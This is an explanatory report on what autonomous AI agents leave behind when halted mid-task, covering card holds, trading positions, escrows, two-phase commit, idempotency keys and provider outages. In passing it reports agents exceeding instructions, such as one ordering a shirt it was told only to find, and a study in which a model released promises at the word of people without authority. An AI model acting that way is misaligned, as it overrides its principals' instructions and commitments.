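# Orphaned commitments when autonomous AI agents are halted mid-task

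## What an AI agent leaves behind when it stops

An orphaned commitment is an order, payment, reservation or financial position that an AI agent has set up with another party, that remains in force after the agent stops, and that nobody has yet taken over. Agents now buy goods, hold trading positions, put money in escrow and arrange work with other agents. When an agent goes offline, a supplier may still be packing its order, and its position on an exchange may still be gaining or losing money by the minute.

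*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". The person or firm for whom it acts is its principal. Principals vary a good deal in how much they know about the work in progress. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, treats autonomy as the amount of work a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. This interval matters when an agent is halted, because the principal may know nothing about the work done during it.

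The language model inside an agent produces text, which tool calls turn into action. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software around it sends the request to a tool, and the reply returns to the model as new text. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lists database queries, calls to other programs' interfaces (APIs) and computations as examples of what tools can do. A halt is any stop the agent did not choose, including a crash, an outage, a suspension, frozen payments or a deliberate shutdown.

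### Why the effects outlast the program

When an agent places an order, the merchant's system checks it, writes it into the merchant's database and returns a confirmation, which the agent records. The order exists once it is in that database, whether or not the agent keeps running. The same is true of a position on an exchange's books, money locked in a program on a blockchain, or a booking that another firm's agent has accepted.

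In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use the term external commitments for such effects of an agent's actions on the world, which the agent does not own and often cannot literally undo. Of the 435 works they coded on agents with lasting memory and state, only 27 offered any means of rollback. Restarting the agent from a saved copy does not help much either. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out that this restores the agent's memory but leaves an email, a booking or an update on a remote system unchanged.

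An agent can leave commitments behind even when it cancels a task in an orderly way. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip. It cancels the hotel but is left with the flight ticket, which is non-refundable. This happens even though the agent is still running and knows what it bought.

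After a halt, someone else has to work out what happened from records that several firms hold. Luitel (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt but not buy it, and orders it anyway. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

### What counts as a commitment

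Computer scientists settled on a definition of commitment long before language models. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), where x is the debtor, who owes something to the creditor, y; p is the condition that discharges the debt; and G is the context, the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. When an eBay seller owes a buyer a parcel, the seller is the debtor and eBay is the context.

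Singh requires the condition p to be judged in the world, not in any agent's mind. Singh's later essay in *Commitments in multiagent systems* distinguishes an agent's internal commitment to its own plan from a social commitment, which one party owes to another. A social commitment can exist regardless of what the parties believe or intend. Halting an agent therefore interrupts its plan but leaves its commitments to others in place.

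A stopped agent can leave behind more than promises, so "commitment" needs a somewhat broader definition here than Singh's. A commitment is an obligation, a reserved resource or a financial exposure that the agent has created outside itself. It becomes orphaned when the agent is halted and stays orphaned until someone takes it over or it ends through fulfilment, cancellation or the passing of a deadline.

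When an agent halts, it stops supervising the tasks it has delegated. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent that delegates a task must monitor it, and step in if it goes wrong, until the commitment ends. If the delegating agent halts, the other agent may keep working even though the delegator no longer checks the result.

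With an orphaned commitment, nobody is acting, whereas two similar terms in the literature describe an agent that is present and acting on bad information. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) uses "orphaned effect" for an outside effect that a restored agent has lost its own record of, so that the agent may repeat the action. Trofimov and Novikov use "orphaned compensation" for a refund or similar correction that an agent issues without knowing whether the original payment happened.

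### Drafts, mistakes and failed steps

An unfinished draft, such as an order form half completed in the agent's own memory, has had no outside effect, and the principal can forget about it. *Cordon* (2026), a design for grouping agents' tool calls into transactions, treats an external effect as committed once it is sent to a service, a user, a network endpoint or an API. The agent's notes are not always a reliable record of what was sent. The Atomix system of Mohammadi and colleagues holds an outgoing email at a gate and reports it to the agent as queued, then discards it if the surrounding task fails. Someone reading the agent's log after a halt could easily think the email had been sent.

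A wrong action is mistaken but complete. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The journalist had reason to complain, but the purchase needed nothing more from the agent, so switching it off afterwards would have changed nothing. An orphaned commitment, by contrast, may be exactly what the principal wanted, made correctly and on good terms, and still cause a loss because nobody follows it up.

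An ordinary failed step more closely resembles an orphaned commitment, since it can also leave a task half done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car. The RAC software logs every tool call. When the car booking fails, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, uses the log to cancel the earlier bookings. This recovery requires a running process that receives the error. If the agent and its recovery software stop after the hotel booking, there may be no error, because the airline and the hotel each have a valid reservation and no reason to query it. A log in durable storage may survive the halt, but someone still has to read it to find the bookings.

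### The workshop at 14:00

Take an invented workshop that uses copper and leaves its purchasing to an agent. At 14:00 a halt stops the agent. At that moment it has four matters open:

- (a) It has asked a supplier to collect $12,000 on the workshop's card and has received no reply.
- (b) It holds a $50,000 long position in copper futures, which are contracts to buy copper at a later date for a price agreed now. A long position gains when the price rises and loses when it falls. Behind it stands $5,000 of margin, the deposit that covers losses.
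- (c) It has placed $2,000 for an inspection agent in an on-chain escrow, a program on a blockchain that holds money under fixed rules. The escrow expires at 18:00.
- (d) A haulier's agent is holding a freight slot for the workshop until 16:00, and two further agents are waiting on that slot.

None of these is a mistake. If the agent had kept running, it would have checked on the payment, watched the copper price, dealt with the inspection, and either used the slot or let it go. In some cases the workshop is also the one owed. The haulier owes the workshop the slot, and halting the agent removes the party that was going to use it.

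### Three questions to put to any commitment

The four matters differ in three ways that determine what a sensible person would do about them at 14:05: whether the commitment changes while nobody acts, whether it can be undone and what would be lost by undoing it, and who else can act on it.

The copper position keeps changing in value while nobody acts, for as long as the market is trading. A 1% fall costs the workshop $500, a tenth of its margin deposit, and a 10% fall uses up the whole deposit. The freight slot and the escrow have fixed deadlines, two and four hours away. The card payment poses a different problem, because the workshop doesn't know whether it went through. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish what happened in the world from what the agent has observed, and "unknown" describes only the observer's state. Unless the request is still queued, the $12,000 has either moved or not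 moved by 14:00. Waiting doesn't change which of these happened, but the consequences can build, because the supplier may ship the goods or give the stock to another customer.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Commitments to other parties nearly always fail the last condition, because an arrangement exists only if the other party knows about it. A supplier can refund $12,000, but the refund is a second payment in the opposite direction (a compensation), and the supplier has to agree to it.

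How easily an agent can make such a correction varies widely, even within one task. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example of a holiday booking, the agent can get a refund on the flight, must pay a fee to cancel the hotel, and cannot recall the confirmation email.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. They judged that 203 of the tools do more than read information, and placed 115 of those (57%) in the most severe class. That class includes any message meant for outsiders, even one the sender can later delete. The labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 150 with AI assistance, only about half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were more severe.

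The experiments with files and databases show how the first two questions are connected. Restoring a file to its earlier contents worked well if nobody had changed it since, but if a colleague had added something, restoring it erased the colleague's work. An undo that is safe when the agent is halted can therefore do damage an hour later. The same problem can arise with the workshop's freight slot once the waiting agents have arranged their own work around it.

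In Singh's scheme, others can in principle act on a commitment after the agent that owes it, the debtor, has stopped. The debtor can cancel a commitment, within the rules of the context, but the creditor or the context can also release it without the debtor. A new debtor can take it over, and the creditor, if authorised, can pass the claim to someone else. In practice, whoever steps in must know that the commitment exists and be able to reach it, which is why Ding and colleagues want every outside effect to carry a link back to the records that justified it.

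The people and agents with the strongest interest in a commitment may have no right to change it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call that right "standing" and give it to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. They tested whether current models respect standing, using scripted workplace chats in which an AI assistant had promised something to one member of a team and another person then tried to call it off. With no policy stated, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs where a colleague without standing directly told it to. A one-paragraph policy on who may release a promise cut its unauthorised releases of all kinds from 28% of runs to 1%.

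The two agents waiting on the workshop's freight slot have no authority over it. One of them might still tell the haulier's agent that the workshop has dropped out, and the haulier's agent might then give the slot away. This is a guess based on an experiment in a single firm's chat, and agents from separate firms may be warier of each other. Wei and colleagues count asking the creditor as the right response to a second-hand report like this one, and in their tests the creditor always answered. Here the creditor is the workshop's agent, which will not answer, so the haulier's agent can get an answer before 16:00 only if it has another way to reach the workshop.

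## Where agents get stopped, and what each stop cuts off

The workshop's agent depends on several outside firms. A model provider runs the language model, a host runs the software around it, suppliers and exchanges accept the agent's login details, and payment services move the agent's money. Any of these firms can halt the agent by refusing to serve it. Most also serve many other customers, which makes them chokepoints where a single refusal can halt many agents at once.

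The halt at 14:00 could have come from any of them. The workshop's options at 14:05 depend heavily on which one it was, because the agent may have lost its reasoning, its memory of the task, or its ability to act on other systems or to pay.

### The model provider

When a model provider stops responding, the agent can no longer reason but keeps nearly everything else. The host still has the task log, the login details and any timers. The host's software sends the next request to the model, gets an error, and then retries, waits or gives up, depending on how its developers wrote it. The supplier and the exchange don't see the error or how the software handles it.

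Most of these stops are outages. Anthropic traced a 78-minute outage on 14 December 2025 to a network routing mistake that dropped traffic bound for the servers behind its Claude models (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2025). The outage of 23 November 2026 also lasted 78 minutes, from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an independent tracking page that reproduces Anthropic's official notices. It affected Claude's apps, coding tool and API. Anthropic described the problem as "elevated errors", so some requests probably still succeeded, and it deployed a fix within 18 minutes of its first notice. The tracker doesn't give the number of users affected.

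A government order caused a much longer stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the order came from the US Commerce Department. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

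The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly 19 days offline.

Anthropic's other models worked throughout, so an agent could keep going if its host switched it to one of them. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from a platform for software developers, reports that everyone who had selected Fable 5 in the platform's agent chat got an error until they chose another model themselves. Notion, a workspace app, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the notice reproduced in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

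An agent that needs a person to choose its new model stays halted until someone notices. Automatic replacement avoids this delay, but the new model can rely only on the log, which may be wrong about what the agent sent. Neither Anthropic nor the two platforms explained what happened to tasks that were running when Fable 5 became unavailable.

### The host and its software

If the host goes down, the model is still available and the agent's login details still work, but nothing is using them. The task log is often stored on the same host, in which case the principal cannot read it until the host is back up.

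On 11 November 2026, OpenAI's customers could not start new runs of its Workspace Agents for 9 hours 42 minutes, according to the official notices collected in APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether runs already under way continued. Even if they did, an agent that works in short scheduled runs could have left commitments unattended, for example if one run had placed an order and the outage blocked the later run that would have checked on it. An earlier fault, on 31 August, stopped ChatGPT Work users from starting new tasks or continuing existing ones. It lasted about 5.4 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in IsDown's *ChatGPT Work seeing elevated errors and latency* (2026).

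A 78-minute outage starting at 14:00 would end at 15:18, while the haulier's agent was still holding the freight slot. Also starting at 14:00, an outage of 5.4 hours would end at 19:24, after both the slot and the escrow had expired, and one of 9 hours 42 minutes would end at 23:42. The copper position would be unattended throughout each outage.

Suspending an account can also cut off access to the agent's records. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine fintech firm. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, employees lost access to workflows and data without a clear warning, and Anthropic later restored the accounts. The summary does not include how long the suspension lasted. If a firm's agents ran under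 such accounts, staff trying to find out what an agent had ordered might be locked out of the only log.

### Credentials, and the key that cancels

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the agent may act there. Revoking it stops the agent from acting on that system but leaves its reasoning and memory intact. This is an obvious response to a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, because it works whether or not the agent cooperates. Revocation does not affect orders the agent has already placed.

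Cancelling an order also takes a credential, often the same one used to place it. The key that let the workshop's agent buy copper futures would also let it sell them, and the agent would normally cancel a supplier order through the account it used to place it. If someone revokes these credentials at 14:00, the agent may be able to identify exactly what needs undoing but be unable to undo it.

Separating permission to read from permission to write does not solve this. On 29 April 2026, a fault disabled "write actions" for some of the connectors that link ChatGPT to a company's other software, according to the OpenAI notice in IsDown's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026). Write actions change something in the other system, such as by cancelling a booking. An agent without them could still look up its bookings but could not cancel them before they ran out.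 OpenAI's interim remedy was for company administrators to switch the permissions back on by hand.

This remedy worked because the administrators had their own logins. Someone at the workshop could likewise sign in to the exchange with a personal password, or phone the supplier, if they knew about the position and the order.

The on-chain escrow is different because a blockchain accepts any valid transaction signed with the right private key, and no company can revoke that key. Many firms, however, leave their keys with a custody service that signs on their behalf and can refuse to do so.

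### Cards, processors and stablecoins

After a payment freeze, an agent can still reason, remember and log in. It can also keep making commitments it cannot pay for, unless its software detects the freeze and stops it.

Whether a payment already in progress can be completed or refunded depends on whose account is frozen. If the bank that issued the workshop's card blocks it, new payments fail, but purchases the bank has already approved normally go through, and the supplier can normally still send a refund. A payment processor handles card payments for merchants, in this case the supplier. If the processor freezes the supplier's account, the supplier may be unable to return the $12,000 even after agreeing to, and the workshop's credentials, though still valid, don't help.

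A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Issuers can block individual blockchain addresses. The code of USDC, issued by Circle, stops a blocked address from both sending and receiving, while Tether's USDT contract on Ethereum stops it only from sending. Suppose the workshop's $2,000 escrow is in USDC and Circle blocks the workshop's address. The escrow program could not return the money to that address at 18:00. If the escrow were in USDT and Tether blocked the address, the money would arrive, but the workshop could not move it.

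An instructive mass freeze of payments predates AI agents. Wirecard Card Solutions, the UK arm of the German payments company Wirecard, issued the cards behind several finance apps, including Curve, Pockit and ANNA. The German parent filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020, after disclosing that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The next day, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ordered the UK arm to stop all regulated activity to protect customers' money. The apps' customers could no longer use their cards, and many could not reach their balances. The regulator lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

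The freeze may well have kept the money safe. It also stopped customers from paying bills that fell due over those four days, though they had done nothing wrong and many had probably never heard of Wirecard. An agent paying with one of those cards would have been stopped too, and it could not have found the cause in its own software.

### Notice, scope and the chance of return

An outage, a suspension, a model withdrawal and a payment freeze can all appear to an agent as a failed request. They differ in how much warning the principal gets, how many others lose service at the same time, and whether it makes sense to wait.

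| Kind of stop | Notice | Who is cut off | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Some or all users of a service | Very likely, usually within hours |
| Account suspension | Often none | One person or firm | Depends on a review; likely if the suspension was a mistake |
| Withdrawal of a model | None to several months | All users of the model, or one group of customers | Low after a planned retirement; uncertain after a government order |
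| Payment freeze | Usually none | One account or address, or all customers of an issuer | Depends on the issuer or regulator; may take days or never come |

Waiting is usually reasonable in an outage. APIStatus.watch counted 61 incidents at OpenAI over 90 days, 10 of them major or critical. A typical incident lasted 1 hour 34 minutes. Many of these incidents would not have halted an agent, because the count covers all of OpenAI's services.

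Restoring a suspended account may not undo every effect of the suspension. When OpenAI restored a group of accounts it had suspended by mistake, it still had to sort out the effects on users' subscriptions and credits. An agent stays halted if its account comes back without its credits.

Planned model retirements give the most orderly warning. Heroku (2026), a cloud host, marked several models as deprecated on 15 June 2026 and set 15 July as their last day. During that month, requests still succeeded but came back with a warning. Afterwards they would return an error code indicating that the model was gone. The warning is in a part of the reply that software reads and people seldom see, so developers who never wrote code to look for it could go the whole month without noticing it. A retirement may also cover only some uses of a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but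 kept it available to developers through the API (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

A provider can also withdraw its models from one business customer, and so from everyone who reaches them through that customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It said it could not be confident that Cursor's new owner would keep to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but withheld future models in the meantime. Euronext reported that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the two companies were in talks.

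*When Your AI Provider Says No*, a blog post by the software company OmbuLabs, cites Truell's figure of about 5% for OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic. It contrasts Cursor with Windsurf, a competing tool, which said it got less than five days' notice when Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025.

OpenAI told Cursor's users that they could keep using its models by supplying their own API key, but only in the desktop app. Cursor does not support this for cloud agents, background agents or automations. The workaround therefore helps a developer at the computer but not unattended agents, whose commitments are the least likely to have anyone else following them.

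Parts of the US government got the longest notice, six months. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Accounts differ on which agencies got the six months. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop at once and the Pentagon got six months. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) describes the six months as a phase-out for agencies using the products at various levels.

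The Pentagon then moved its deadline to 29 September, after earlier dates of 27 August and 2 September, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). CBS News reported that an earlier memo had also given contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, and allowed one official to exempt mission-critical activities. Much of the time was for people to adjust. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the staff who rely on the old one takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

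The same government gave Fable 5's users no time in June. Its stated reason was a suspected security flaw, which is a stronger case for haste than the contract dispute in February. But in February the government was also the customer whose work would have been disrupted, which may help explain why it allowed itself six months.

### What nobody has counted

There appears to be no public count of the purchases, trading positions or funds that halted agents have left stranded. Status pages show how many minutes a service was failing, and GitLab's report also includes a rise in error rates. None of these records gives the number of agents that were partway through a task or the value of their open commitments.

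Severity labels don't show how many agents, if any, held open positions when a service was interrupted. GitLab rated the loss of Fable 5 as severity 3, and the tracker's copy of Notion's notice lists an interruption of almost 19 days as "minor". Those ratings are reasonable for services whose users could switch to another model.

No single firm is well placed to do the counting, because the model provider sees only that requests stopped and the exchange sees only the position. The principal could connect the two but may not know which provider was involved, because the model provider behind a software product often doesn't appear on the invoice, as OmbuLabs points out. An estimate would need the number of agents running when a service failed, the share with open commitments, and the value of those commitments. Providers could supply the first figure from their logs. The other two would have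 to come from the firms that use the agents, and a firm that has lost money this way has little reason to publicise it.

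## Half-completed purchases and payments whose outcome is unknown

At 14:05 nobody at the workshop can tell whether its $12,000 card payment went through. If a database crashed halfway through a payment within its own records, it would either finish the payment or undo it on restarting. This guarantee that a group of steps takes effect entirely or not at all is called atomicity. It is hard to extend to a purchase that involves an agent, a supplier and a bank, because each keeps its own records.

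### How a database recovers from a crash

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traces atomicity to contract law, where a deal binds either all the parties or none. In a database, a transaction is a group of actions that takes the records from one consistent state to another. It either commits, and all its effects last, or aborts, and none do.

Databases commonly do this with a write-ahead log. Before changing a record, the database writes the old and new values to a log on storage that survives a crash. Suppose a bank is moving $12,000 between two of its own accounts and its database crashes after reducing the first balance. When the database restarts, it reads the log. If it finds an entry marking the transaction as committed, it uses the new values to complete the transfer. Otherwise, it restores the old balance.

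Gray compares the log to the trail of crumbs that Hansel and Gretel left in the woods, which a bird ate. An agent's log has a similar weakness if the only copy is on the host that has gone down.

Some actions, such as a cash machine paying out, can't be undone using a log. The database delays these actions until the transaction commits. A crash could still interrupt them, so each action has a number, and the system ignores any action whose number it has already handled.

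### When several databases must agree

Two-phase commit extends atomicity to several databases by having one computer, the coordinator, collect votes from the others. Suppose the bank and the supplier agreed to handle the workshop's purchase this way, with the workshop's agent as coordinator:

1. The agent sends the transaction to both. The bank is to pay $12,000 and the supplier is to allocate the copper.
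2. Each checks that it can do its part, locks the records involved, logs enough to go either way, and sends the agent a vote of yes or no.
3. If both vote yes, the agent logs the decision to commit and sends it to both. If either votes no, it sends an order to abort.
4. Each carries out the decision and releases its locks.

Now suppose the agent halts just after the bank votes yes. The bank cannot safely cancel, because the agent may already have told the supplier to commit. It cannot safely pay either, because the supplier may have voted no. The bank therefore has to keep the $12,000 locked. It could ask the supplier, which would know the outcome if it had voted no or had received the decision. But if the supplier had also voted yes and was still waiting, neither could proceed.

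*Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case with three databases in which the coordinator and the second database crash after the third has voted. The third cannot find out whether the second committed before crashing, so it must wait, with its records locked, until one of the others recovers.

Skeen also worked out what a protocol needs to avoid such waits. No database may be in a position where, as far as it can tell, one of the others might have committed and another might have aborted. No database may commit until all the others know that everyone voted yes. Adding an intermediate step between voting and committing satisfies both conditions. The proof assumes a network that never fails and that reliably reports which computers have crashed, but on the internet a crashed agent can look the same as a slow one.

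*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a later design that replaces the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, which can make progress as long as at least F + 1 of them are working. With three coordinators (F = 1), one can fail without holding up the transaction.

### Why merchants and banks do not join in

Even with a more reliable coordinator, the participants have to give up control. Gray likens two-phase commit to a wedding, in which anyone who has said "I do" can no longer back out alone. An airline that voted yes would have to keep a seat locked until the customer's agent announced a decision. If the agent ran only on Claude Fable 5 and halted when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026, the airline could have waited almost 19 days. A dishonest customer could lock every seat on a plane by sending agents that collected the airline's votes and then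 stopped responding.

Locks also do more harm the longer they last. In 1981, according to Gray, the largest airlines and banks had about 100 transactions active at any instant, and each lasted a second or two, whereas an agent's purchasing task can easily last for days. Longer transactions overlap more, which makes deadlocks, where two transactions each wait for records the other has locked, more common. By the estimate Gray cites, deadlocks increase with the square of the number of concurrent transactions and the fourth power of their size, so doubling the size of every transaction would produce 16 times as many deadlocks.

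Gray found that the transaction concept "crumbles" when applied to a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking is a complete transaction for the airline, car rental company or hotel. The travel agent can reverse a booking only through a compensating action, such as a cancellation. Online commerce also copes without atomicity, the guarantee that either all steps take effect or none do. The essay *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* has a section on this approach.

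When a bank approves a card purchase, it sets the money aside for the merchant, much as it would after voting yes in two-phase commit. But this hold expires after some days even if nobody completes or cancels the purchase, so a halted agent cannot lock up the customer's money forever.

### From authorisation to refund

A card purchase begins with authorisation, in which the merchant sends a request through its payment processor and the card network to the bank that issued the card. If the bank approves, it places a hold on the amount, which reduces what the customer can spend, but no money moves yet. The merchant then captures the payment by asking to collect the money, often when it ships the goods. The banks settle with each other afterwards. Many online shops authorise and capture in a single step.

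A merchant that changes its mind before capture can void the payment. Its processor then sends the customer's bank a reversal message asking it to release the hold. If the merchant's system gets no answer to an authorisation request, it can also send a reversal to cancel whatever the bank may have approved. Once the payment has settled, the merchant has to issue a refund instead.

None of these steps needs the customer's agent, so the supplier can capture the payment and ship the copper while the agent is offline.

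| Stage reached | What a halt can leave behind | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Order sent, card not yet authorised | An order waiting in the supplier's queue | The supplier, if the workshop asks in time |
| Authorised, not captured | A hold on the card and an order in progress | The supplier, by voiding the payment; otherwise the hold lapses |
| Captured | A charge, and goods on their way | The supplier, by refunding; the cardholder may also be able to dispute the charge |
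| Voided, reversal not yet processed | A hold that is no longer needed | The bank that issued the card |
| Hold lapsed | An order the supplier may still try to fill and charge for | The supplier or the workshop, by cancelling the order |
| Refund promised, not sent | Money owed to the workshop | The supplier, if someone reminds it |

Even a successful void may not free the money at once. The payment processor Mollie warns merchants in *Place a hold for a payment* that it cannot guarantee a release, because the bank that issued the card decides whether and when to lift the hold.

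How long a hold lasts depends on the network, the processor and the type of purchase. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) gives US merchants' banks, from April 2024, 10 calendar days from authorisation to process an online purchase initiated by the cardholder, and five days for one initiated by the merchant, such as an instalment or a charge to a stored card. The limit is 30 days for hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms when the authorised amount is an estimate. Purchases by agents have no separate category. If an agent asks a supplier to charge a card it has on file, the limit could be five or 10 days, depending on how the supplier labels the payment.

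Processors often set different limits on how long a card payment can be held before capture. Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment* gives a default of seven days for online payments on most card networks, though some merchants can extend this to up to 30. Mollie also allows seven days for Visa cards but 30 for Mastercard. Revolut requires merchants to capture Mastercard pre-authorisations within 29 days, one day before they expire. Someone clearing up after an agent shouldn't rely on a general figure, since the exact deadline may be on record. Stripe, for example, includes it in the data for each charge, which the supplier can look up.

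A hold can also disappear from the customer's account before the merchant has given up on the payment. Nets' *How long does an online transaction remain authorized?* (2025), a help page from a Nordic processor, says banks reserve the money for three to 30 days, most often seven. But merchants can try to charge the card for 60 days on one Nets product and 365 on another, though the bank may refuse after the first seven days. If the $12,000 hold vanished after a week, the workshop could not conclude that the supplier had dropped the order. Visa does, however, treat processing a payment too late as grounds for a dispute.

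### What the missing reply could mean

A step is in doubt when someone has requested it and does not know its outcome. The workshop's agent asked the supplier to collect $12,000, and any of the following could be true at 14:05:

- The request never reached the supplier.
- The supplier has the request in a queue and has not yet acted on it.
- The supplier tried the card and the bank declined it.
- The bank authorised the payment, but the supplier has not captured it.
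- The supplier captured the payment, and only its reply went missing.

If a replacement agent sends the order again, this does no harm if the first request never arrived or the bank declined it. In the other three cases, the supplier could process both orders and charge the card $24,000. Even if the supplier noticed the duplicate before capture, two holds could take up $24,000 of the card's limit for days and cause the bank to decline other purchases. The supplier might query two identical orders on the same afternoon, but it might also assume the customer wanted twice as much copper.

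Doing nothing is risky too, because the workshop may be waiting for copper that nobody is going to send.

A sender can safely repeat a request if it has attached an idempotency key, a label that prevents the request from being carried out twice, much like the numbers on Gray's deferred actions. Suppose the first order had the key "copper-0417". The supplier's system stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of placing a new order.

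With the key, the workshop can resend the request in all five cases without the total exceeding $12,000. If the first request never arrived, the supplier treats the second as the original. If the first is in the queue, the supplier matches the second to it and doesn't add another order. If the bank declined the card, the supplier repeats that answer, and the workshop can decide whether to start a new attempt under a new key. If the bank authorised the payment or the supplier captured it, the workshop gets the missing confirmation.

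This works only if the supplier's system supports idempotency keys and still has this one on record. The key also covers only requests from the workshop to the supplier. If the supplier loses contact with its payment processor while charging the card, it needs a second key, or a reversal message, to avoid charging twice.

A status query is a safer first step because it doesn't order anything. The supplier might answer that the payment is complete, declined or still pending. If the supplier has no record of the request, the workshop still can't be sure the order won't go through, because the original request may be delayed on its way to the supplier. Resending the order with the same key avoids a duplicate, because the supplier will ignore whichever copy arrives second.

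All of this depends on having the key. If the agent kept it only in its own memory or on the host that has gone down, neither the staff nor a replacement agent can use it. A replacement agent can't solve this by inventing a new key, because the supplier's system will treat its request as a new order. The ordinary software around the model should therefore create the key and, before sending the order, save it with the supplier's contact details and the amount somewhere the workshop can reach without the agent. If the software sent the order first, a halt before it saved the key could leave an order with no key on file.

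Without the key, someone can still phone the supplier with the time, the amount and the last digits of the card. They can also check the card issuer's app, where a pending $12,000 charge would show that the bank had authorised a payment. If no charge appears, the order may still be in the queue.

### Signed permission to buy

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the related problem of how a merchant and a bank can tell that an agent has permission to make a purchase. It also creates records, held by other firms, that could help after a halt.

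Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent needs two signed authorisations, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for that basket. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the basket signed by the merchant, so any later change to the goods or the price can be detected.

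If the principal is present, the principal approves the exact purchase. Otherwise, the principal signs open mandates, which set limits, such as buying only copper, from an approved supplier, for no more than $12,000. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own private key to sign closed mandates for that one purchase. The open mandates include the matching public key, so the merchant and the payment firms can check that this agent has the principal's permission.

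The agent then sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, the firm that holds the principal's payment details, and gets back a credential for this payment. It passes that credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant, whose processor takes the payment. The merchant must send the agent a checkout receipt whether it accepts or rejects the order. The processor must send a payment receipt to both the agent and the credential provider.

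The credential provider's copy of the receipt is the one that helps the workshop. If the agent halts before passing on the credential, the credential provider will have issued it but received no receipt from the processor. If the agent halts later and the payment succeeds, the credential provider will get the receipt that the agent missed. Until a receipt arrives, the workshop can't tell whether the supplier never got the order or is still working on it.

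AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. Suppose the workshop's manager signs one at 13:30 that expires at 14:30. A forgotten copy should be useless that evening, even to someone who has stolen the agent's key. But a short outage can outlast the mandate. If the agent came back at 15:18 after a 78-minute outage, the manager would have to sign again. Expiry doesn't cancel anything either, so a payment the supplier accepted at 14:10 would still stand.

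#### The rejection rule and the replacement agent

Once an agent has presented an open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one. This stops the agent from using the same permission to approve several purchases. The rule makes sense for an agent that is still running, because the agent can try one supplier, get a refusal and move on to the next.

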